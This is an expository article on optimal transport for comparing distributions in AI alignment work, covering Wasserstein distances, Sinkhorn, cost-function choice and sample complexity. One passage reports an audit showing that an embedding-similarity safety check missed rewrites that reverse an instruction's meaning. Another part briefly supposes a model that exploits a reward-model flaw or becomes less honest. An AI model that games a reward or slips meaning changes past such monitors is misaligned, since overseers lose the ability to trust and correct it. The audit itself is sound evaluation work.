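# Optimal Transport in AI Alignment: Uses and Limits

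## What does optimal transport compute?

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. Builders had to dig earth out of one place and pile it up in another, and Monge wanted to know where each load should go to minimize the total carrying. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich reworked the problem for economic planning, and computers now solve his version. Machine-learning researchers use optimal transport because they often need to compare two distributions, such as a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

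AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and it needs such comparisons too. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons (or from another AI's judgements) to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. The score is a substitute for human judgement and can be wrong.

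Embeddings and activations also come up often. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model assigns to a text or an image, so that similar items tend to lie close together. An activation is the vector inside a model at one layer and one position in the text. Reward scores form a distribution on a line, while embeddings and activations form clouds of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The same definitions of transport apply in both cases, though the line is far easier to work with.

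### From a map to a plan

Optimal transport treats a distribution as one unit of mass spread over some points. Source point $x_i$ holds mass $a_i$, and target point $y_j$ receives mass $b_j$. The lists $a$ and $b$ are the marginals, and each adds up to 1. The user also chooses a cost function $c(x, y)$, which gives the cost of moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$.

Monge's problem looks for a transport map $T$, a function that sends each source point to a single destination. The map must deliver exactly the right mass to every target point, and among all maps that do so, the best one minimises

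$$\sum_i a_i \, c(x_i, T(x_i)).$$

Monge's problem can have no solution, because there may be no map that carries the source to the target. Suppose the source has all its mass at one point, and the target has half its mass at each of two points. No map works, because a map cannot split the mass at a point. In the opposite direction the problem is trivial, because the only possible map sends both points to the one. So Monge's problem is not symmetric, as a distance should be.

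Kantorovich allowed splitting. A transport plan is a table $P$ in which the entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Row $i$ must add up to $a_i$ and column $j$ must add up to $b_j$, so that all the mass leaves and all of it arrives. The problem becomes

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \ \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_j)\, P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to the row sums } a_i \text{ and the column sums } b_j.$$

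The total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of $P$, so standard linear-programming software can find an optimal plan. A valid plan always exists, because the table with entries $a_i b_j$ has the right sums. Peyré (2025) also proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that, for $n$ source points and $m$ target points, some optimal plan has at most $n + m - 1$ nonzero entries. With a thousand points on each side, fewer than two thousand of the table's million entries need to be nonzero, so an optimal plan can split mass but doesn't have to split it much. A transport map is the special case in which every row has one nonzero entry.

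### Wasserstein distances, with an example

When the cost function comes from a distance $d$ between points, the lowest total cost gives a distance between distributions:

$$W_1 = \min_P \sum_{i,j} d(x_i, y_j)\, P_{ij}, \qquad W_2 = \Big( \min_P \sum_{i,j} d(x_i, y_j)^2\, P_{ij} \Big)^{1/2}.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are both Wasserstein distances. $W_1$ is the average distance that a unit of mass travels under the best plan. $W_2$ squares the distances before averaging them, so a few long moves increase it more than many short ones that cover the same total distance. Like any distance, each is zero only when the two distributions are identical, is the same in both directions, and cannot be shortened by going through a third distribution.

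Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1, 4 and 7 to three answers from an old language model, and scores of 2, 3 and 10 to three answers from a new one. Each answer carries a third of the mass, so at least one optimal plan pairs each old score with a different new score, and there are six ways to do that.

| Old scores 1, 4, 7 go to | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10 | 5 | 11 |
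| 3, 2, 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 2, 10, 3 | 11 | 53 |
| 3, 10, 2 | 13 | 65 |
| 10, 2, 3 | 15 | 101 |
| 10, 3, 2 | 15 | 107 |

The top row wins on both counts. Dividing by three gives $W_1 = 5/3$ and $W_2^2 = 11/3$, so $W_2$ is about 1.91.

The best matching pairs the points in sorted order, lowest with lowest, middle with middle, and highest with highest. On a line, sorted order is always optimal when the cost is a convex function of the difference, such as plain or squared distance. Peyré proves this with an exchange argument. If a lower source point goes to a higher target than its neighbour does, swapping the two targets never raises the total cost. Repeating the swap removes every crossing, and only the sorted matching has none. Sorting both lists is therefore enough to find an optimal matching for these costs.

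With plain distances, the best plan may not be unique. For example, we can move the points 1 and 2 to 2 and 3 either by shifting each point by one or by leaving the 2 in place and moving the 1 to 3. The total distance is 2 in both cases. Squared distances break the tie in favour of the shift, which totals 2, while the other plan totals 4. The value of $W_1$ is the same either way, but anyone who uses the plan itself needs to know which one the software returned.

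#### Comparison with KL divergence

The usual measure of difference in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,|\, q) = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

KL divergence compares the two probabilities at each point and does not depend on how far apart the points are. In the example, the new model gives the score 1 probability zero and the old model gives it one third, so the divergence from old to new is infinite. It is infinite in the other direction too. Adding 100 to every new score leaves it infinite, while $W_1$ rises from 5/3 to 101. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point and the two points differ. $W_1$ is then the distance between the points, and KL is infinite.

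That advantage is real but easy to overstate, because analysts rarely apply KL to raw points without sorting them into bins first. With one bin below 5 and another from 5 to 10, both models have two scores in the low bin and one in the high bin, so the divergence drops from infinity to zero. KL on sparse data therefore depends heavily on the binning. When the two distributions overlap well, KL is finite and has the advantage that, unlike optimal transport, it needs no cost function.

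### Two cases with a formula

Most transport problems need a numerical solver. Two do not, and applied work leans on both.

#### The quantile map on a line

Sorted matching extends from lists of scores to any distribution on a line. Let $F_\alpha(x)$ be the share of the source $\alpha$ at or below $x$, and define $F_\beta$ in the same way for the target $\beta$. The optimal map is

$$T(x) = F_\beta^{-1}(F_\alpha(x)).$$

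The map finds the percentile of $x$ in the source and returns the value at the same percentile of the target. A score at the 90th percentile of the old model goes to the 90th percentile of the new one. The map never reverses the order of two scores, though it can make them equal. It needs a source in which no single value has positive probability. If 40% of the answers share one score, a map must send them all to the same value, and only a plan can spread them over several.

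$W_1$ is also the area between the cumulative curves $F_\alpha$ and $F_\beta$. In the example, the curves differ by one third between 1 and 2, between 3 and 4, and between 7 and 10, so the area is $1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3$, as before.

#### The affine map between Gaussians

In more than one dimension, points have no natural order to preserve. For squared distance, the mathematician Yann Brenier proved that there is exactly one optimal map if the source has a density (its mass spreads smoothly, with no lumps) and both distributions have finite variance. This map is the gradient of a convex function. On a line, the derivative of a convex function is increasing, so the result generalises the sorted matching. The theorem does not give a formula for the map.

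Gaussian distributions, the bell curves of statistics, do have one. A mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ fix a Gaussian completely. The covariance records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. When neither cloud is flat in any direction, the optimal map is affine, meaning a linear stretch plus a shift:

$$T(x) = m_\beta + A(x - m_\alpha), \qquad A = \Sigma_\alpha^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_\alpha^{1/2}\,\Sigma_\beta\,\Sigma_\alpha^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_\alpha^{-1/2}.$$

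The matrix $A$ stretches or squeezes the source cloud along perpendicular axes until it has the target's shape. On a line, with standard deviations $\sigma_\alpha$ and $\sigma_\beta$, it is just the ratio $\sigma_\beta / \sigma_\alpha$, and the cost is

$$W_2^2 = (m_\alpha - m_\beta)^2 + (\sigma_\alpha - \sigma_\beta)^2.$$

If the two covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity matrix and the map collapses to

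$$T(x) = x + (m_\beta - m_\alpha).$$

When two Gaussians have equal covariance, optimal transport moves every point by the same vector, the difference of their means. Researchers who edit activations often add this vector, usually without mentioning transport. Transport can improve on this edit only if the distributions differ in spread or shape.

Real data are not Gaussian, but practitioners often use the formula anyway, with the mean and covariance of their samples. In the score example, the old scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2.45, and the new ones have mean 5 and standard deviation 3.56. The affine map sends 1, 4 and 7 to about 0.64, 5 and 9.36. These values have the same mean and standard deviation as the new scores, but none of them is a score that the new model received. The Gaussian formula also gives a squared distance of 2.23, well below the true 11/3. It can never exceed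 the true value, because it gives the smallest squared distance possible between any two distributions with those means and covariances.

One part of the Gaussian formula holds for every distribution. Peyré shows that $W_2^2$ is the squared distance between the means plus the $W_2^2$ between the two distributions after each has its mean subtracted. In the example, the shift in average score accounts for $1$ of the $11/3$, and the change in shape accounts for the other $8/3$.

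### Duality: the same distance without a plan

$W_1$ has a second definition that never mentions a plan:

$$W_1(\alpha, \beta) = \max_f \ \Big( \text{average of } f \text{ over } \alpha \;-\; \text{average of } f \text{ over } \beta \Big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such functions 1-Lipschitz. In words, $W_1$ is the largest gap in averages that any function of limited steepness can show between the two distributions.

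Let $f$ equal 1 at the old scores 1, 4 and 7, 0 at the new scores 2 and 3, and $-2$ at the new score 10, with straight lines in between. Its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. It averages 1 over the old scores and $-2/3$ over the new ones, a gap of 5/3. For any function with this slope limit, no plan can move the scores a smaller average distance than the gap. The sorted matching moves them exactly 5/3 on average, so it is optimal.

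Duality has two practical uses. First, it guarantees that if some quantity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its averages over the two distributions differ by at most $L \cdot W_1$. This bound loosens as $L$ grows, and a quantity that jumps, such as whether a model refuses a request, has no finite $L$ in a continuous space. Second, duality lets researchers estimate $W_1$ by training a neural network, called the critic, to approximate $f$. The hard part is limiting the network's steepness. Early versions capped the size of each weight, which Peyré describes as a heuristic that does not faithfully impose the constraint.

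### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn steps

Exact solvers become slow on large problems. For $N$ points on each side, Zhu and colleagues give a running time that grows as $N^3 \log N$. Entropic regularisation trades some accuracy for speed. It changes the objective to

$$\min_P \ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij},$$

with $C_{ij} = c(x_i, y_j)$ and the same row and column sums as before. The added term is smallest when the mass spreads evenly over the table, so a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a more diffuse plan. The new problem has exactly one solution, and that solution has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$ with $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$. Only the scaling factors $u$ and $v$ remain unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by alternation:

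1. Compute the table $K$ and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Set $u_i = a_i / \sum_j K_{ij} v_j$. The rows now have the right sums.
3. Set $v_j = b_j / \sum_i K_{ij} u_i$. The columns now have the right sums, and the rows drift slightly off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are close enough.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of cells in the table, and graphics processors do the arithmetic efficiently. Peyré credits Marco Cuturi's entropic formulation with making transport practical for large-scale machine learning.

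Entropic regularization biases the plan. In the score example, with plain distances and $\varepsilon = 1$, the plan sends only about 73% of the mass at 1 to the score 2, and nearly all the rest to 3. The transport cost rises from 1.67 to about 1.95. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, the plan approaches the table $a_i b_j$, which does not depend on the cost function. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches an exact optimum, but the algorithm needs more rounds. A sensible $\varepsilon$ depends on the typical size of the costs, so a value that works for one embedding may be useless for another.

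The entropic cost can also mislead because it is generally not zero between a distribution and itself, since the blurred plan moves mass that could have stayed in place. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by taking the entropic cost between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and subtracting half the cost from $\alpha$ to itself and half the cost from $\beta$ to itself.

### Leaving some mass unmatched

Ordinary transport has to match all the mass, including outliers. In the example, the pair 7 and 10 contributes 3 of the 5 units of distance. Partial transport moves only a chosen amount of mass $m$. The marginals become upper limits, and the optimal plan moves whichever mass gives the lowest total cost. With $m = 2/3$, it keeps the pairs 1 to 2 and 4 to 3 and drops the pair 7 to 10, for a cost of $(1 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. Every old score is at least 1 away from every new score, so no plan that moves two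 thirds of the mass can have a lower cost.

Dropping the 10 makes sense if it was a data-entry error. But if the new model produced it by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, partial transport has discarded the most important observation in the set.

Unbalanced transport sets a price in place of an amount. It drops the fixed row and column sums and adds a penalty for departing from them:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{row sums} \,|\, a) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{column sums} \,|\, b).$$

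Here KL includes a correction for totals that differ. The KL penalty reduces each pair's mass according to its distance instead of dropping pairs outright. For the three scores, a pair at distance $\delta$ keeps a share $e^{-\delta/(2\tau)}$ of its mass. At $\tau = 1$ the two close pairs keep 61% each and the distant pair keeps 22%. At $\tau = 10$ the shares are 95% and 86%. As $\tau$ grows, the plan approaches ordinary transport. Replacing the KL penalty with one on the absolute difference in mass separates matched from discarded mass more sharply, which is much more like partial transport.

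Both methods add a setting, $m$ or $\tau$, that the user has to choose. A low cost from partial or unbalanced transport means little unless we also know what share of the mass the plan moved.

### Averages of distributions, and maps from plans

The Wasserstein barycentre is an average of several distributions. Given distributions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ and weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ that add up to 1, it is the distribution $\eta$ that minimises

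$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, W_2^2(\eta, \mu_k).$$

On a line, each percentile of the barycentre is the weighted average of the distributions' values at that percentile. With equal weights, the barycentre of the scores 1, 4, 7 and 2, 3, 10 is 1.5, 3.5, 8.5, whereas pooling the data would give all six original scores. Pooling two narrow bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 10, gives a distribution with two humps. Their barycentre is a single bell curve of the same width centred at 5, where almost none of the data lie.

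Barycentric projection has a similar name and does a different job. It turns a plan into a map, which users need when they want to move individual points. It sends each source point to the average of its destinations, weighted by the mass that goes to each:

$$T(x_i) = \frac{1}{a_i} \sum_j P_{ij}\, y_j.$$

When a plan does not split the mass at $x_i$, this average is the single destination. When it does, the average can land where the target has no mass. Suppose the source has a third of its mass at each of 1, 4 and 7, and the target has half at each of 2 and 10. The optimal plan sends the mass at 1 to 2 and the mass at 7 to 10, and it splits the mass at 4 equally between them. The projection therefore sends 4 to 6, where the target has no mass. The projected points 2, 6 and 10 no longer have the target distribution, which a transport map is supposed to reproduce. Entropic plans split nearly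 every point, so their projections pull points towards the middle of the target.

### What the user must supply

Everything above follows mechanically once three inputs are in place: a cost function, two marginals and samples from the distributions.

Zhu and colleagues treat the cost function as a modelling choice, since the data do not determine it. They show that changing the cost function can change the optimal plan even when the marginals stay the same. Using the absolute difference between reward scores as the cost assumes that a rise from 1 to 2 matters as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Using the distance between embeddings makes the cost depend on which items the embedding model places close together.

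The marginals specify how much mass each point holds. By default, every sample gets equal weight, which can force matches between unlike samples. If refusals make up 30% of one dataset and 10% of the other, an ordinary plan must match at least a fifth of the total mass between refusals and non-refusals, however high the cost of those matches. Fixing the marginals assumes that every part of the source has a counterpart in the target, in the right quantity.

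Nobody observes the full distribution of a model's answers or activations, so users compute transport between finite samples and treat the result as an estimate. Two separate samples from the same distribution will almost always have a positive Wasserstein distance between them, even though the true distance is zero. In high dimensions, this error can shrink very slowly as the samples grow.

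## Who chooses the cost function, and what does it change?

A transport plan is optimal only for the cost function that the user supplied, which assigns high values to some differences and values near zero to others. Monge's builders had an obvious cost, the distance they had to carry the earth. Texts have no such obvious distance, so whoever chooses a cost function for them has to judge which differences matter.

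Suppose a hospital compares dosing advice from two versions of a model. The old version produced "Take 5 mg" and "The dose is fifty milligrams". The new version produced "Take 50 mg" and "The dose is five milligrams". Each text has half of its version's probability mass. The hospital could compare the texts using either of two invented cost functions. The wording cost is 0.1 for two texts with similar wording and 0.6 otherwise. The meaning cost is 0 for two texts with the same dose and 1 otherwise.

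| Plan | Total wording cost | Total meaning cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg" to "Take 50 mg"; "The dose is fifty milligrams" to "The dose is five milligrams" | 0.1 | 1 |
| "Take 5 mg" to "The dose is five milligrams"; "The dose is fifty milligrams" to "Take 50 mg" | 0.6 | 0 |

The best plan under the wording cost pairs each text with one that gives a tenfold different dose. The meaning cost reverses the plan, though the solver works correctly in both cases.

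The meaning cost can also miss changes. Its lowest total is zero because both versions recommend 5 mg half the time and 50 mg half the time. Zero is the right answer if the hospital wants to know whether the overall mix of doses changed. But if "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" were the two versions' answers to the same patient, that patient's dose changed, and the hospital should compare those two answers directly instead of pairing answers by optimal transport.

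The meaning cost also assigns the same cost to an overdose, an underdose and a change from 5 mg to 6 mg. A doctor might want overdoses to have a higher cost. Optimal transport allows this because a cost function need not be symmetric, though the result is then no longer a distance. How much higher the cost of an overdose should be is a value judgement that more samples of the model's answers won't settle.

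### The usual choices

In practice, few people write a cost function from scratch. They pick one of a handful of standard ones.

| Cost function | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | Straight-line distance | Differences that barely move the embedding |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | The angle between two vectors | The same differences, and the vectors' lengths |
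| Mahalanobis distance | Straight-line distance after stretching or shrinking chosen directions | Any change in a direction's importance from one region to another |
| Distance between ordered answers | Steps on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | People's reasons, and unequal gaps between steps |
| Distance between reward vectors | Differences in several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness | Whatever the reward models fail to score, or score wrongly |

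The choice of embedding model often matters more than the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance. If every embedding has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same optimal plans.

Users can also add costs together. Let the cost in the dose example be the wording cost plus $\lambda$ times the meaning cost. The plan that matches wording then costs $0.1 + \lambda$, and the plan that matches doses costs $0.6$. The solver therefore pairs different doses when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and equal doses when it is above 0.5. If wording differences were recorded on a scale a hundred times larger, the switch would come at $\lambda = 50$. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend normalising quantities with different units, such as a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand, before combining them. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$, but normalising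 makes it easier to interpret.

Multiplying the whole cost by a positive constant changes an entropic plan but not an exact one. With the wording cost and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Sinkhorn plan sends 99% of the mass to the text with similar wording. Dividing the costs by ten with the same $\varepsilon$ lowers that share to 62%.

### Does embedding distance miss what matters?

For small edits, embedding distance behaves much like the invented wording cost. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96.

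A badly chosen threshold could explain that result, but transport doesn't use a threshold. It depends on whether the right pairs are closer than the wrong ones. Frias also measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a rewrite with a changed meaning lies further from the original than a faithful rewrite does. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the changed rewrite is always closer. For changed quantities or units, the AUROC was 0.16 in one test set and 0.07 in another. For weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", it was 0 and 0.125. For negation, it was closer to guessing, at 0.43 and 0.44.

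Reversing an instruction can move its embedding less than restating it does, partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. Across nine embedding setups and 20 instructions, a reversal moved the embedding less than a full restatement in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. If a solver could send an instruction to either one, the reversal would have the lower transport cost.

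Despite these results, embeddings may still contain the relevant information. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that shared the same number of words with the original, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, while the encoder in the audited system was near chance. Frias's matched test set has only 80 pairs and one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain.

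Other papers report similar problems with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple three-sentence negation test. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) finds that in two models that embed sound and text together, a negated query lies at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of itself.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a model that embeds images and text. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. So the vector encodes negation, but the ordinary similarity score captures it poorly. A Mahalanobis cost could give that direction more weight, which would increase the distance between a concept and its negation. However, ranking images along that direction gave an AUROC of only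 0.70, so the added weight would help but not solve the problem.

Numbers are at least as hard for embeddings. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, and the test was whether the correct answer's embedding lay closer to the question's. The models averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly. Removing the surrounding sentence also helped in general, which suggests that a sentence's topic obscures its number. A standard embedding therefore may not reliably separate 5 mg from 50 mg.

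How well embedding-based detectors catch factual errors depends on how the errors arise. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors that compare a model's answer with its source documents. When Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, a detector that combined embedding distance with two related scores caught 96% of them and flagged no correct answers. On plausible errors written by ChatGPT, embedding distance alone had to flag every correct answer to catch about 95% of the false ones. GPT-4o-mini, when asked to judge the same kind of answers, caught 67% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings would wrongly flag about 78% of correct answers at that detection rate.

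*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar overlap for biographies of researchers. Answers that showed real knowledge of the person had a mean similarity of 0.88 to the reference text, compared with 0.80 for the other answers, and no threshold separated the two groups. A made-up biography can name the right field and still be wrong about everything else. Under an embedding cost, replacing a true answer with a plausible false one therefore often adds little to the transport cost.

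There is much less direct evidence about harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines seven pairs of harmful prompts with a semantic similarity of at least 0.70. In one pair about self-injury, only one prompt includes the aim of understanding and avoiding the risks, which should make it less harmful. In another pair, about animal abuse, one prompt asks for more graphic detail. Similar prompts can clearly differ in harm, but we can't estimate how often they do from seven pairs.

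### Learning the cost from data

If no standard cost fits, the user can try to learn one. Two recent methods both learn a Mahalanobis cost,

$$c(x, y) = (x - y)^\top A\, (x - y),$$

where the matrix $A$ sets the price of each direction. They differ in what they learn it from.

#### Learning from the plan itself

Jawanpuria, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Riemannian Approach to Ground Metric Learning for Optimal Transport*, learn $A$ and the plan together, without any known pairs. Minimising the transport cost alone would set $A$ to zero and make every move free. They prevent this by adding the trace of $A^{-1}D$, which grows without limit as $A$ shrinks. Here $D$ is a matrix that the user picks, and their experiments use the identity. The algorithm then alternates:

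1. Start with the plan $P_{ij} = a_i b_j$, which spreads every source point over all the targets.
2. Compute $C = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(x_i - y_j)(x_i - y_j)^\top$, which records how far the plan moves mass in each direction.
3. Set $A = C^{-1/2}$. A direction with a mean squared move of 4 gets weight 1/2, and one with a mean squared move of 1/4 gets weight 2.
4. Run Sinkhorn with the new cost, and return to step 2 with the new plan.

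They tested the method on handwritten digits, using transport to move 500 labelled images towards an unlabelled target set. They then gave each test image the label of the nearest moved image. When all ten digits were equally common in the target, squared Euclidean distance was more accurate, at 85.2% against 82.4% for the learned cost. When one digit made up half of the target, the learned cost was more accurate, at 81.5% against 73.1%. A fixed Mahalanobis cost that evened out the data's spread in all directions reached only about 46%. On twelve tasks with photographs of objects, the learned cost averaged 83.5%, against 82.0% for squared Euclidean distance.

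So the cost function can matter a great deal, and learning it can help. But none of the four steps refers to what people care about. The algorithm assigns a low cost to movement in a direction because the current plan moves mass a long way in that direction. If a new model differs from the old one mainly by being less honest, the algorithm could assign a low cost to becoming less honest. Jawanpuria and colleagues also used labels from the target data to tune the strength of the entropic term, which a user without such labels can't do.

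#### Learning from known pairs

Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, start from a few source points whose true destinations they know. Their method has three steps:

1. Average $(x - y)(x - y)^\top$ over the known pairs to get a matrix $\Sigma$, which records the directions of the true moves.
2. Set $A = (I + \eta\Sigma)^{-1}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the known pairs affect the cost.
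3. Solve the ordinary transport problem with this cost.

Distances shrink along the observed moves and stay the same in directions perpendicular to all of them. Naumann and colleagues tested this on sensor readings taken hours apart, where the true pairing is known. The table gives the average distance between where the plan sent a reading and its true destination.

| Data | Squared Euclidean cost | Cost from 5 true pairs | Cost from 5 shuffled pairs |
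|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 1 hour apart | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Air quality, 6 hours apart | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Home appliances, 1 hour apart | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Home appliances, 6 hours apart | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.98 |

Even one true pair reduced the error in every setting. A single matrix fails when the right direction varies from place to place, so they also built a nonlinear version. On two crescent-shaped clouds rotated by 90 degrees, 40 known pairs cut the error from 1.33 to 0.10 with the nonlinear version, but only to 1.06 with a single matrix. They chose their settings by searching for the best results, so new users should expect somewhat smaller improvements. They also warn that unrepresentative pairs can mislead the solver.

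The dose example shows what this method could do for text. We can place the four texts on a plane so that a change of wording moves a text 0.6 along one axis and a change of dose moves it 0.1 along the other. These distances reproduce the wording cost. If we supply "The dose is fifty milligrams" and "Take 50 mg" as a known pair, the wording distance shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.06 at the strength that Naumann and colleagues used for the sensor data. This is less than the dose distance of 0.1, so the plan now pairs equal doses. If we instead supply "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg", the dose distance shrinks to 0.01, and the bad plan, which pairs different doses, has an even lower cost. In a real embedding, wording and dose won't sit neatly on separate axes, and shrinking one may shrink the other too.

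#### Would the supervision exist for harm or honesty?

For harm, it probably would. The two items in each pair should be equally harmful but differ in ways the user wants to ignore, like a dangerous request and its paraphrase. People or language models can write these pairs in bulk. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does something similar for negation and hedging, fine-tuning embedding models on contrasting examples that a language model wrote. Someone must still decide which requests are equally harmful, which is the original value judgement, but it is easier to inspect in a list of examples than in a matrix.

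A cost function for honesty is harder to learn because a false statement can be an honest mistake. To build a pair of equally honest answers, users need to know what the model believed as well as what is true. They can do this for simple questions with known answers, but not easily for questions that are too hard for people to check. A cost learned on the simple questions may not carry over to the hard ones.

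### Checking a cost before trusting it

Zhu and colleagues warn that a cost based on badly chosen features can distort distances and reduce performance in reinforcement learning. They also describe a case where transport itself may add little. Some methods reward an agent for reaching states that transport matches to an expert's states, but a 2026 study by Dong, Omori and Ross found that simpler rewards for being near the expert can do equally well. So when transport appears to work, the improvement may come from the features rather than the transport plan. Zhu and colleagues say the field still lacks controlled experiments to separate the two effects.

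Users can run some of those experiments themselves before solving the transport problem. Following Frias's design, they can write four variants of each of several texts, combining the same or opposite meaning with similar or different wording. A cost meant to track meaning should place both same-meaning variants closer to the original than either opposite-meaning variant. Someone else should write a second set for the final test. Frias used the matched test set to fit one repair, which combined similarity with word overlap. The repair then scored 75% on one set of rewrites but only 53% on another set from a separate writing session, compared with 50% for guessing.

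The next check is to solve the problem with two or three defensible costs and compare the resulting plans. For two plans $P$ and $Q$, $\sum_{i,j} \min(P_{ij}, Q_{ij})$ is the share of mass that both assign to the same pairs. In the dose example this share is zero. A low share is a reason to read the pairs on which the plans disagree, though it isn't always a problem, since near-ties can produce different plans with almost the same cost.

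Rescaling the cost is just as easy. For a composite cost, the user can halve and double the weight of each term and look for a point where the conclusion flips. For entropic or unbalanced transport, the user can also multiply the whole cost by a constant while holding $\varepsilon$ or $\tau$ fixed. If the conclusion depends on the units, the user needs a reason for choosing them.

A final check is to shuffle the information that is supposed to make the cost work, then rerun everything. For a learned cost, this means shuffling the known pairs, and for an embedding cost, assigning the embeddings to the wrong texts. The shuffled pairs of Naumann and colleagues beat the squared Euclidean cost in three of the four rows above, probably because they still reflect the overall shift and spread of the data. If they had compared their method only with squared Euclidean distance, Naumann and colleagues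 would have credited the true pairs with some improvement that wrong pairs can also produce.

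## How many samples does transport need?

A transport estimate based on too few samples can be inaccurate even with a good cost function. A developer comparing two versions of a model may have only a few hundred or a few thousand answers from each, and the distance between those samples can differ greatly from the distance between the distributions that produced them.

### The cost of extra dimensions

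Let $\mu$ be a distribution and let $\mu_n$ put mass $1/n$ on each of $n$ independent draws from it. If $\mu$ is bounded and has a density in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ at least 3, the expected error shrinks like

$$\mathbb{E}\, W_1(\mu_n, \mu) \approx C\, n^{-1/d}.$$

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace this result to Richard Dudley's work in the late 1960s. For bounded data in one dimension, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. An ordinary average converges at that rate in any number of dimensions, but transport converges more slowly with each added dimension.

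A counting argument shows why. Suppose we draw 512 points from a uniform distribution over a ten-dimensional cube. Cutting every axis in half gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smaller cubes. The sample can occupy at most 512 of them, so at least half the mass lies in cubes that contain no sample point. Any plan from the sample to the true distribution must move mass into those empty cubes from outside, typically over a sizeable fraction of a small cube's side. To halve that distance, we need cubes with half the side. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ of those, and the same argument applies to a sample of 524,288 points, 1,024 times as many. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) turns this argument into a proof for any $d$ of at least 3.

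| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after going from 100 to 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 63% |
| 20 | about a million times | 79% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ times | 99.5% |

The one-dimensional row is for $W_1$. $W_2$ can need 16 times as much data when the distribution sits in separate clumps.

Activations in language models often have thousands of dimensions, and labelled alignment datasets often have hundreds or thousands of examples. If activations varied across all of these dimensions, collecting a hundred times as many examples would barely reduce the estimation error.

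The counting argument applies to any $n$ points, so choosing them more cleverly does not help. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, show that without further assumptions, typically no estimator improves on the rate of the raw sample, even one that smooths the sample first. Assuming a smooth density improves the rate, but this assumption is hard to defend for embeddings of a finite set of texts, which have no density.

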